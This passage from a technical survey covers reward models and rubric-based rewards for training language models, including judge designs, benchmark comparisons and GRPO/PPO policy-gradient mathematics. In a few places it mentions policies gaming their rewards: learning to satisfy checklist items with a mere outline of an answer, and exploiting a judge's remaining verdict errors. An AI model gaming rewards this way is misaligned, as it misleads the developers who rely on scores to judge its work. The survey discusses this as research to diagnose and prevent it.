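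The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is 1.2 for gaps of up to 2 points and 1.4 for larger ones. With the grades from the IRPM example, the evaluations of the preferred response receive rewards of 1.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 0. The penalty is 0.5 for badly formatted output and 1 for an invalid grade.

When Jian and colleagues replaced $f$ with a constant 1.3, their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training, as the gaps between good and bad responses shrank. PaTaRM and IRPM both ended up encouraging separation up to a limit, although their collapses seem to point in opposite directions, since IRPM's came from rewarding larger gaps. PaTaRM's bonus has only two levels and doesn't grow beyond a gap of 2 points, and IRPM's margin also requires a clear gap when people had a strong preference. The constant can't fully explain the collapse of Jian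 and colleagues' judge, because IRPM with a constant reward didn't collapse.

PaTaRM also gives the judge a fixed main rubric for each type of task, such as usefulness for chat or correctness and logic for code, and the judge adds one to three criteria of its own before it grades. In one example, the prompt asked for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. The judge gave 8.3 to an answer that recommended soaking it in vinegar and 4.8 to a vaguer answer about scrubbing with a brush.

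The judge wrote these criteria separately for each response. It marked both answers on usefulness, simplicity and safety, but marked only the brush answer on comprehensiveness, giving it 4 out of 10. The extra criterion would have lowered the brush answer's plain average only from 5.0 to 4.75, but a difference that small could decide the order of two close responses. Adding the judge's own criteria to the fixed rubrics brought only a small gain overall. In an ablation on RewardBench, the judge reached 80.4% with the fixed rubrics alone, 81.2% with only its own criteria and 81.4% with both.

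On RewardBench, PaTaRM scored 84.3% at 8 billion parameters, below the 86.3% for Bradley–Terry models trained on the same data. On RM-Bench it did much better than they did, scoring 78.7% against 70.3%. Most of that lead came from the hard pairs, where the worse response has the more attractive style. IRPM's 8-billion-parameter judge scored 85.7% on RewardBench and 77.9% on RM-Bench. PaTaRM and IRPM used different training data, but both contrast a response's grades with those of the other response, and their similar results suggest that this contrast accounts for most of their performance.

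Neither method ties a grade to an absolute level of quality. Adding 1 to every grade for a prompt changes neither the rewards nor the Bradley–Terry loss. The overall level of the grades comes from the starting model and the grading instructions, and it can drift during training. Over 160 training steps, the average grade that PaTaRM's smaller judge gave to preferred responses fell from 7.8 to 6.7, and the average for rejected ones fell from 4.5 to 2.0. A developer who keeps only responses graded 7 or higher would need to reset that threshold after retraining the judge.

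### Where pairwise judges remain ahead

PaTaRM (Jian et al.) offers the cleanest comparison between grading responses separately and judging them side by side, because it tests the same trained judge both ways. Although the judge had learned only to grade single responses, its accuracy was 2.5 to 3.2 points higher when it saw both responses and chose the better one, on both benchmarks and at both model sizes. The gain was largest on RM-Bench's chat pairs, where the smaller judge went from 66.4% to 74.5%. On that benchmark's safety pairs, separate grading was better by 2.7 points. A judge can usually tell whether a response is unsafe without seeing another one, but small differences in helpfulness are easier to see side by side.

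The table compares these judges with two strong pairwise judges, J1 and RM-R1, using figures reported by Song et al. and Jian et al.

| Judge | Responses seen at once | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaTaRM, 8B | one | 78.7 | – | 84.3 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | two | 81.9 | – | 87.0 |
| IRPM, 32B | one | 79.6 | 74.6 | 87.3 |
| IRPM, 32B, average of 8 | one | 84.8 | 77.7 | 91.2 |
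| RM-R1, 32B | two | 83.9 | 78.4 | 90.9 |
| J1, 32B | two | 90.3 | 71.4 | 93.6 |

Pairwise judges clearly outscore pointwise judges on RM-Bench and RewardBench when each response gets only one evaluation. When eight evaluations are averaged, IRPM matches RM-R1, but J1 still scores higher on both tests. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, which is too large to distinguish most of these models. When Song and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges of both types with the same number of sampled evaluations, the pairwise judge scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher.

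This lead in accuracy didn't produce a better policy in the training runs. Using IRPM as the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 47.9% to 54.0%. With four evaluations per response, which took about as much compute as pairwise judging, accuracy rose to 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1 as the reward. In a separate timing test, judging took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM, 560 with RM-R1 and 133 with a Bradley–Terry model.

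### A judge that grades and ranks

A judge can also score and rank responses in one evaluation. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental judge that the company Gnani.AI built while developing a model for English and eight Indian languages. The judge reads two responses, reasons about them, gives each a helpfulness score and then must rank one above the other. Its training data include preferences as well as target scores for the judge to match.

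The judge earns +4 for a correct ranking. Errors in the two scores and in the strength of the ranking reduce the reward through a Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. The judge loses another 0.5 if its outputs disagree, for example if it scores the first response higher but ranks the second one first. An evaluation with no readable verdict earns −8, which is lower than any evaluation with a readable verdict can earn.

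In 78% of groups, every sampled evaluation ranked the same response first. The evaluations in such a group either all earn the +4 or all miss it, so GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average. This leaves only small differences in how accurate the scores are, which keep the group useful for training. Standard GRPO would then magnify these differences by dividing by the standard deviation.

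Raj and colleagues subtract the group's average reward from each evaluation's reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing can make a trivial improvement in a score count for more than choosing the right response. Suppose four evaluations all rank the pair correctly and earn 3.9, 3.8, 3.8 and 3.7. Subtracting the average gives advantages of 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.07 would turn them into 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. In another group, two evaluations rank the pair correctly and earn 3.8, and two get it wrong and earn −0.2. Their advantages are 2 and −2, which dividing would shrink to 1 and −1. Without division, the advantage for a correct ranking in the second group is 20 times the advantage for the slightly better score in the first.

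The judge, which has 26 billion parameters, scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, while a judge with 235 billion scored 87.3%. Most of its lead came from the hard pairs. Gemini Flash labelled the Indian-language preferences used to train the judge, and the researchers didn't check the judge's verdicts against those of people who speak the languages, so the result is weak evidence of how well it judges Hindi or Tamil. On a subset of JudgeBench it scored 88.3%, but only 83.7% when they capped its output at 4,096 tokens, because some evaluations ended before the verdict. A developer should therefore test a judge at the output limit it will have during training, and count how many evaluations reach a verdict.

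## Scoring a response against a rubric

A judge that gives one overall grade has to choose its own criteria, which can change from one evaluation to the next. A rubric fixes the criteria and their weights in advance. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. Chen and colleagues call a rubric atomic if every criterion is a yes-or-no question, and analytic if the judge grades several dimensions on a scale. Atomic rubrics suit instructions and facts, which a judge can check one at a time.

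### Combining weights and verdicts

Criteria with positive weights describe what a good response does, and criteria with negative weights describe errors. Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $v_j$ be 1 if the judge finds in the response what the criterion describes, and 0 if not. The credit $g_j$ is $v_j$ when the weight is positive and $1-v_j$ when it is negative, so a response earns credit for avoiding an error. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

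$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,g_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Suppose a rubric has two criteria with weights of 5 and 3, and an error with a weight of −2. A response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the error earns 5 + 2 = 7 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.7. If it makes the error, it earns 5 points and its reward is 0.5.

*RuACT* (2026) reverses the verdicts on negative criteria in this way. HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations, uses a different convention, described in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, an error subtracts its points, and the total is divided by the sum of the positive points alone. The response in the example would score 5/8, or 0.625, without the error and 3/8, or 0.375, with it. Both scores are increasing linear functions of the same point total,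 so they rank the responses to a prompt identically and give the same advantages in GRPO.

Clipping breaks this equivalence. The training reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides by the positive weights and raises any negative result to 0. A response that meets neither positive criterion then gets 0 whether or not it makes the error, so the penalty has no effect on the weakest responses. The first formula would give such a response 0 with the error and 0.2 without it. Published HealthBench scores can differ for the same reason, since the protocol clips only the average over all conversations, whereas *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each response's score.

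The sign of a criterion's weight can also cause mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues word their error criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give them positive weights. But the two example rubrics they print each contain an error criterion with a weight of −1. One of these criteria describes a fault and the other describes the absence of one, so a program that treated both alike would penalise good responses on one of the two prompts.

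### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues built about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. Language models wrote the criteria from reference answers and labelled each one essential, important, optional or pitfall. The researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

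Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of using a rubric. In the first, the judge decides each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts using fixed weights. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one grade from 1 to 10. The single grade produced the strongest policies overall. They describe fixed weights as more controllable but sometimes brittle.

One medical prompt shows how a weighted sum can fail. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. With the weights used in training, a response that interprets the patient's data accurately, applies the formula correctly and recommends the full 780 without mentioning the risk would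 earn 2.0 of 5.3 points. A response that says only "about 150 milliequivalents" would earn 1.9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the general problem that a response can make up for a critical failure by meeting easier criteria. A judge that grades the response as a whole can treat the wrong dose as decisive, but the developer then can't see which criterion lowered the grade.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. With a plain grade from 1 to 10 as the reward, the policy scored 23.9%. Adding a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer raised the score to 32.0%. Rubrics that the model wrote with a reference answer gave 35.9%, and physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%. Much of the benefit therefore came from having specific criteria at all, and a good reference answer made model-written criteria about as useful as the physicians'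 criteria. Part of the gain may also come from a stronger model's knowledge, since o3-mini wrote the criteria and the weaker GPT-4o mini applied them.

The importance weights showed no benefit. Policies scored 37.2% with complete rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, 37.2% without the pitfalls and 34.9% with essential criteria only. What appears to be the same configuration scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, so gaps of a point or two may be noise. Only the drop to 34.9% looks large enough to guide a decision.

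Rubrics helped most when the judge was small, and the largest gain, 4.7 points, came with a 7-billion-parameter judge. Across judge sizes, the trained policies scored 22.0% to 25.4% when the judges graded without a rubric and 25.0% to 27.9% with one. A developer who can't afford to have a strong model judge every response can therefore have it write each rubric once and use a cheaper judge to apply the rubrics throughout training.

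### Checklists for following instructions

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to 130,000 ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each request, four small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter model listed the ways a response could fail. The larger model then turned these into yes-or-no questions, each with an importance score from 0 to 100.

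Although the items are yes-or-no questions, the judge scores each from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such scores per item. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, they average its result with the judge's. The reward is the average of all the item scores, weighted by importance.

Each of the two kinds of check catches errors the other misses. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, one response was correct and another mixed several languages into a jumble. The program passed both, and so did the judge when it graded without a checklist. With the checklist, the judge gave the correct response 95.2 and the jumbled one 0.

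Viswanathan and colleagues used these scores to choose the better of two responses, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other and samples no new responses during training. The experiment therefore tests how well checklists identify better responses, but not how well they work when a policy optimises against them for many steps. The table shows how the policy scored after training on pairs chosen in different ways.

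| How the pairs were chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork scalar model, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM scalar model, 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

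The most informative comparison is between the judge with and without a checklist, because the model and the number of samples are the same. The checklist improved all five results, including a gain of 8 points on InFoBench. The comparison with scalar models doesn't fully support the paper's title. Checklists did better on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a response follows instructions. The Skywork model did slightly better on Arena-Hard and far better on AlpacaEval, which test general helpfulness. A list of requirements probably misses some of what makes people prefer one acceptable answer to another.

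Skywork also ranked responses in RewardBench more accurately than checklists did, choosing the better response in 89.9% of the hard chat pairs and 93.0% of the safety pairs, compared with 80.7% and 71.4% for checklists. A developer choosing between them on ranking accuracy alone would have picked Skywork, which made the policy worse at following instructions.

The method requires a lot of computation. Judging with 25 samples per item took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, and using 5 samples reduced this to 40 hours. The 5-sample version performed about as well on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistently on FollowBench, where some requirements are harder to interpret.

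### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. For the instruction-following benchmark in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 prompts and up to 20 criteria for each. Each expert wrote the rubrics for their own prompts, which reduces the risk that a rubric reflects a misreading of the request.

Expert rubrics are too expensive for most training sets, so developers use them to train a model to write more rubrics. He et al. fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on several thousand expert rubrics, then compared the criteria it wrote for other prompts with those written by experts. They used an F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the experts' criteria and adds few of its own. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.64 to 0.79.

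In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used models to write rubrics for about 110,000 prompts. For each prompt, several models draft criteria based on the prompt and a sample response, because criteria based on the prompt alone tend to be generic or irrelevant. Another model merges their lists and removes duplicates. A model then examines two of the best responses and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. For example, a criterion about whether code is correct might become one about whether it handles an edge case efficiently. The rubrics for writing and medical prompts average more than 30 criteria, and even a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model earns only about 60% of the available credit.

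Li and colleagues wrote new criteria for the medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues. Qwen3-14B scored 47.7 on HealthBench after training with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. HealthBench also grades against a list of criteria, so a policy that has learned to cover more points has an advantage there, whether or not readers want the longer answer. Checking 30 criteria separately for each response in a group of 16 takes 480 verdicts.

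How well a long rubric works still depends on the judge that applies it. When Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of one with 120 billion, the policy's score fell from 66.2 to 60.3 on HealthBench and from 79.5 to 71.8 on a second medical test.

Generic criteria take less work to write because one list serves every prompt, but they work less well. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list, with items such as "response is concise", gave worse results than rubrics written for each prompt. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that prompt-specific rubrics written by people better distinguished good responses from bad ones. Viswanathan and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding one universal item to every checklist, which covers whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone. They added it because policies had learned to satisfy the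 specific items with an outline of an answer.

### Why yes-or-no sums produce ties

With ten criteria of equal weight, a sum of yes-or-no verdicts can take only 11 values. Unequal weights allow more, but some combinations of verdicts still give the same score. Under the rubric with weights 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets only the first criterion and makes the error scores 0.5, as does one that misses the first criterion, meets the second and avoids the error.

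The policy learns nothing from tied sums, just as it learns nothing from tied grades. It also learns nothing from a criterion that every response in the group meets or every response misses. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that only 9 to 20% of the variation in rubric-point rewards was between responses to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the rest. That share was 1.2 to 2.2 times as large with the paper's alternative, which draws on item response theory, a method educational testers use to model how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

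A simpler remedy changes the weights for each group. Let $p_j$ be the fraction of responses that earn credit on criterion $j$. One of the baselines in *RuACT* multiplies the criterion's weight by $1+4\eta\,p_j(1-p_j)$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The multiplier is largest when half the responses in the group earn credit. This increases the differences between responses, but a safety criterion can lose influence just because most responses already meet it.

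### Using the judge's confidence

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, reduce ties by using the judge's confidence in each verdict. As with expected grades, the score comes from the probabilities behind the verdict. For criterion $k$, it is the probability of "true" minus that of "false":

$$d_k=p_k^{\text{true}}-p_k^{\text{false}}$$

Each criterion's score runs from −1 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average of these scores. If two responses both meet the first criterion in the example, miss the second and avoid the error, yes-or-no scoring gives each 0.7. For the first response, the judge assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90 to earning the three credits, which gives scores of 0.9, −0.2 and 0.8 and a reward of 0.55. For the second, probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.90 give a reward of 0.22. The first response ranks higher, mainly because it came closer to meeting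 the second criterion.

Rubric-ARROW trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge responses. Both start from Qwen3-8B and first undergo supervised fine-tuning on existing rubrics and GPT-5 mini verdicts. The two models then take turns training with GRPO, using only human or model preferences between two responses as labels.

While the judge learns, the rubric writer stays fixed. The judge's reward uses the same contrast as IRPM, with 1 for an evaluation on the correct side of the other response's average score and 0 otherwise. Jiang and colleagues also show why an average is a better comparison than a single score. Suppose the two responses' true scores differ by $\Delta$ and the judge's scores vary around them with a normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$. An evaluation then falls on the correct side of an average of $n$ scores with probability

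$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the true gap equals the standard deviation, this probability is 76% against a single score and 81% against an average of four.

The judge then stays fixed while the rubric writer learns. The writer produces several rubrics for the prompt, and the judge scores both responses with each of them. A rubric gets a reward of 1 if it gives the preferred response the higher score, minus a penalty if the rubric is long or repetitive. The two phases repeat on new preference data.

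The finished system chose the better response in 73.1% of cases on average over ten tests, compared with 57.3% for Qwen3-8B when the researchers only prompted it to write a rubric and apply it. Supervised fine-tuning, which relied partly on GPT-5 mini's verdicts, had already raised the average to 69.3%. The alternating training, which used only preferences, added less than 4 points. Repeating the whole procedure five times and taking a majority vote raised the average to 75.6%. Jiang and colleagues also trained policies with the scores.

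Their test of tie-breaking gives mixed support for using probabilities. On InFoBench, yes-or-no scoring tied 140 pairs. The judge's probabilities ranked 98 of these correctly, compared with 63 for random numbers, which the researchers used as a control. On IFBench, another test of instruction following, the probabilities ranked 68 of 115 ties correctly, and the random numbers ranked 67. However, the probabilities preserved 234 of the 255 IFBench decisions that had already been right, while the random numbers preserved only 130.

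A fairer control would keep every clear yes-or-no decision and break only the ties at random. On IFBench, this would rank about 312 of the 444 pairs correctly, compared with 315 using the judge's probabilities. On InFoBench, it would rank about 382 of 488 correctly, compared with 408 using the probabilities. The judge's confidence therefore added real information on InFoBench but almost none on IFBench. Because a tie broken at random can produce a large GRPO update in the wrong direction, a developer should check on labelled pairs that the probabilities break ties better than chance.

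### Equal weights don't give equal influence

Finer scores create another problem, which Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call reward gain imbalance in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They score each criterion by the logarithm of the judge's probability for "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "no". A criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, is its average score for responses that meet it minus its average score for those that don't. A judge may assign probabilities close to 0 or 1 when checking whether a response lists five ideas, but much less extreme ones when checking whether its tone is encouraging. The first criterion then has a larger gain and moves the total score more, even if both have the same weight.

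With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains on a dataset called PointRubric averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. Fan and colleagues used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have, to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. This reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%.

To explain this, they split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts. Let response $i$ meet $S_i$ of the $K$ criteria and response $j$ meet $S_j$, with $S_i>S_j$, and let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if response $i$ really meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not. With equal weights,

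$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is how far the judge's score lies from its usual score for responses that meet, or fail to meet, criterion $k$. The base signal is always higher for the response that meets more criteria. The imbalance term widens that response's advantage if it meets the high-gain criteria and narrows it if the other response does.

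Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 6 and 4, which average 10. Response $i$ meets the second and third, and response $j$ meets only the first. The base signal is 10/3, or 3.3, in favour of $i$. The imbalance term is (−4 − 6 − 10)/3, or −6.7, so $j$ wins by 3.3 if the residual is zero. In the data, Mistral-7B's scores likewise ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance term was positive, but only 86.4% when it was negative.

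Rescaling removes the imbalance term, but it also divides each residual by the criterion's gain. A residual of 2 points becomes 0.1 on the criterion with a gain of 20 and 0.5 on the one with a gain of 4. Rescaling therefore gives more influence to errors on the criteria that are hard for the judge to decide.

Fan and colleagues address this by limiting extreme scores. For each prompt, they pool the scores of all responses on all criteria and divide them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that puts scores closest to their cluster's median. They then raise any score below the lower median to that median, reduce any score above the upper median to that median, and leave the rest unchanged. A response's reward is the average of its adjusted scores.

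In the example, suppose response $i$ scores −10, 3 and 2 on the three criteria, and response $j$ scores 10, −3 and −2. Their averages are −1.7 and 1.7, so $j$ ranks first even though $i$ meets more criteria. Clipping the scores to the cluster medians, −3 and 3, changes $i$'s scores to −3, 3 and 2 and $j$'s to 3, −3 and −2. The averages are then 0.7 and −0.7, so $i$ ranks first.

Clipping raised the share of fully correct rankings on PointRubric from 75.3% to 77.2%. Switching to a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised it to 84.9% without clipping, so switching is the better first step for a developer who can run a stronger judge. On a separate part of the dataset, clipping slightly lowered Qwen3.6-27B's share of correctly ranked groups, from 81.6% to 81.0%. All these figures count a ranking as correct if it follows the number of criteria met, so they don't measure whether people would prefer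 the same response. For the same reason, the official importance weights' frequent failure to improve rankings isn't evidence against using weights.

The gains were larger when Fan and colleagues used the scores to train Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria. Its score on WritingBench rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores, to 48.5 with probabilities and to 52.2 with clipping, and the results varied little over three runs. Fan and colleagues didn't train a policy with plain yes-or-no sums, which would be a useful baseline for the more complicated method because they produce fewer ties when there are more than 30 criteria.

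### Rewarding only complete success

When training Beam, Reflection gave a response to an instruction-following prompt a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. These prompts had about 22 criteria on average. Reflection reports that the all-or-nothing reward led to more responses that met every criterion than averaging the per-criterion verdicts or mixing the two.

The company cites a similar result from He and colleagues, who trained Llama 4 Maverick with three different rewards. Before training, the model met every criterion on 51.4% of the AdvancedIF prompts. This rose to 58.1% with an all-or-nothing reward and 53.6% with a reward equal to the fraction of criteria met. They report 55.7% for an equal mixture of the two, but the mixture's scores in the three prompt categories average 52.8%. The ranking varied by category, and the fractional reward did best of the three on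 conversations where instructions carry over from earlier turns, at 64.4% compared with 56.4% for all-or-nothing. The benchmark counts a response as a success only if it meets every criterion, which favours a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward.

An all-or-nothing reward prevents a response from making up for a missed criterion by meeting easier ones, but it can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If a policy meets each of 22 criteria 95% of the time, independently, about 32% of its responses meet them all, and nearly every group of 16 responses includes at least one that does. At 80% per criterion, fewer than 1% of responses meet all 22, and about 89% of groups have no such response, so all the responses in those groups tie at 0.

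Errors in the verdicts also matter more when a response must meet every criterion to earn the reward. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response to a 22-item rubric earns the reward only 64% of the time. If the reward were an average, each wrong verdict would lower it by less than 0.05. He et al. therefore trained their judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with them from an F1 score of 0.52 to 0.73. Even frontier judges reach only about 0.8 against human graders in medicine and science, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and a policy can learn to exploit the remaining errors.

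All-or-nothing scoring suits explicit requirements that one response can meet all at once, provided the policy already succeeds some of the time and the judge is accurate. Partial credit suits medical advice or long-form writing, where even a strong model may earn only 60% of the available points and an all-or-nothing reward would almost always be 0. Probabilities and clipped scores can add detail to partial credit if the developer can access the judge's probabilities.

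When some criteria only make sense together, a developer can require all of them and still give partial credit for the rest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups such criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. For the bicarbonate question, a response could get credit for the calculation only if the final dose is also safe. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead builds a graph of which criteria depend on others, and adjusts the judge's scores to fit the graph before adding them up.

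For reports, spreadsheets and other professional work, Reflection used a weighted rubric. The judge scored each criterion, and the work earned a reward of 1 if the combined score reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. Work with a minor omission can still pass, but the policy gets no extra reward for improving work that already passes. Reflection chose the threshold by experiment, looking for stable training and effective learning. A developer may need to raise it as the policy improves, so that the responses in a group don't all pass.

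## Turning scores into policy updates

A reward model scores finished text, but training can change only the policy's weights. Policy-gradient methods use the score of each sampled response to adjust those weights, making the response more or less probable.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

Leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy's expected reward on one prompt is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

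where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and the sum runs over every possible response. A change in the weights alters the probabilities but not the scores. The gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights raises $J$ fastest, is therefore $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. No computer can go through every possible response, but the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy samples:

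$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

A few samples are enough to estimate this average. For each sample, the algorithm computes $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes the response more probable, and multiplies it by the score. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token's gradient is multiplied by the same score.

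If all the scores are positive, as with 8, 6, 6 and 4 for the career question, this rule pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the worst. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from each score fixes this without changing the average update. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the proof, which needs only the fact that probabilities add up to 1:

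$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The baseline can depend on the prompt but not on the response it is subtracted from.

A small example shows how much noise a baseline can remove. Suppose a policy has one weight, which sets the log-odds of choosing response A, with a score of 8, over response B, with a score of 6. If each has a probability of 50%, $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, sampling A gives an update of 4 and sampling B gives −3. These average 0.5, which correctly favours A, but either sample alone is off by 3.5. With a baseline of 7, A gives $(8-7)\times0.5=0.5$ and B gives $(6-7)\times(-0.5)=0.5$, so either sample alone gives the correct update.

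### Three baselines

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a value model to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens written so far. If the prediction drops after a wrong step in a calculation, the tokens in that step get a negative advantage even if the response began well. PPO also needs only one response per prompt. But the value model takes up a lot of memory, and *DeepSeekMath* points out that it is hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last token. The value model must also learn the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves in each prompt's scores, and any error in its estimate carries over into the advantages.

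The leave-one-out method needs no value model. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to training from human feedback, using the average reward of the other responses in the group as each response's baseline:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The baseline doesn't include the response's own reward, so it adds no bias.

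GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, $\bar r$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $s$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

The group average includes the response's own reward, but this is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that $r_i-\bar r$ is always $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out advantage. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this constant factor. The table shows the results for the career question.

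| Method | Score 8 | Score 6 | Score 6 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2.67 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 |
| Group mean only | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
| GRPO | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

With either group method, all the tokens in a response share one advantage, so the tokens in a correct opening lose probability if the response ends badly. The problem is slightly smaller when responses begin identically, because their shared opening gets the average of their advantages. Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, GRPO is equivalent to training with a reward for each step, estimated from the sampled responses. This averaging helps little with open-ended requests, where responses tend to diverge within a few words.

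### GRPO's clipped objective

Sampling and scoring responses takes much of the compute in a training run, so developers often make several updates with the same batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. GRPO, like PPO, corrects for this and limits how far each batch can move the policy. In the 2024 version from *DeepSeekMath*, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,d_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

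The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ of response $i$ under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The ratio equals 1 at the first update.

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the minimum takes the less favourable of the clipped and unclipped values. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$. Once a token in a good response has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective, so its gradient is zero. The same happens to a token in a bad response once it has become 20% less probable. But if a token in a bad response has become 30% more probable because of updates from other responses, the minimum takes the unclipped value and the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

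The term $d_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy at one token. If $u$ is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the current policy's, then $d_{i,t}=u-\log u-1$. This is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the $|y_i|$ tokens in the response.

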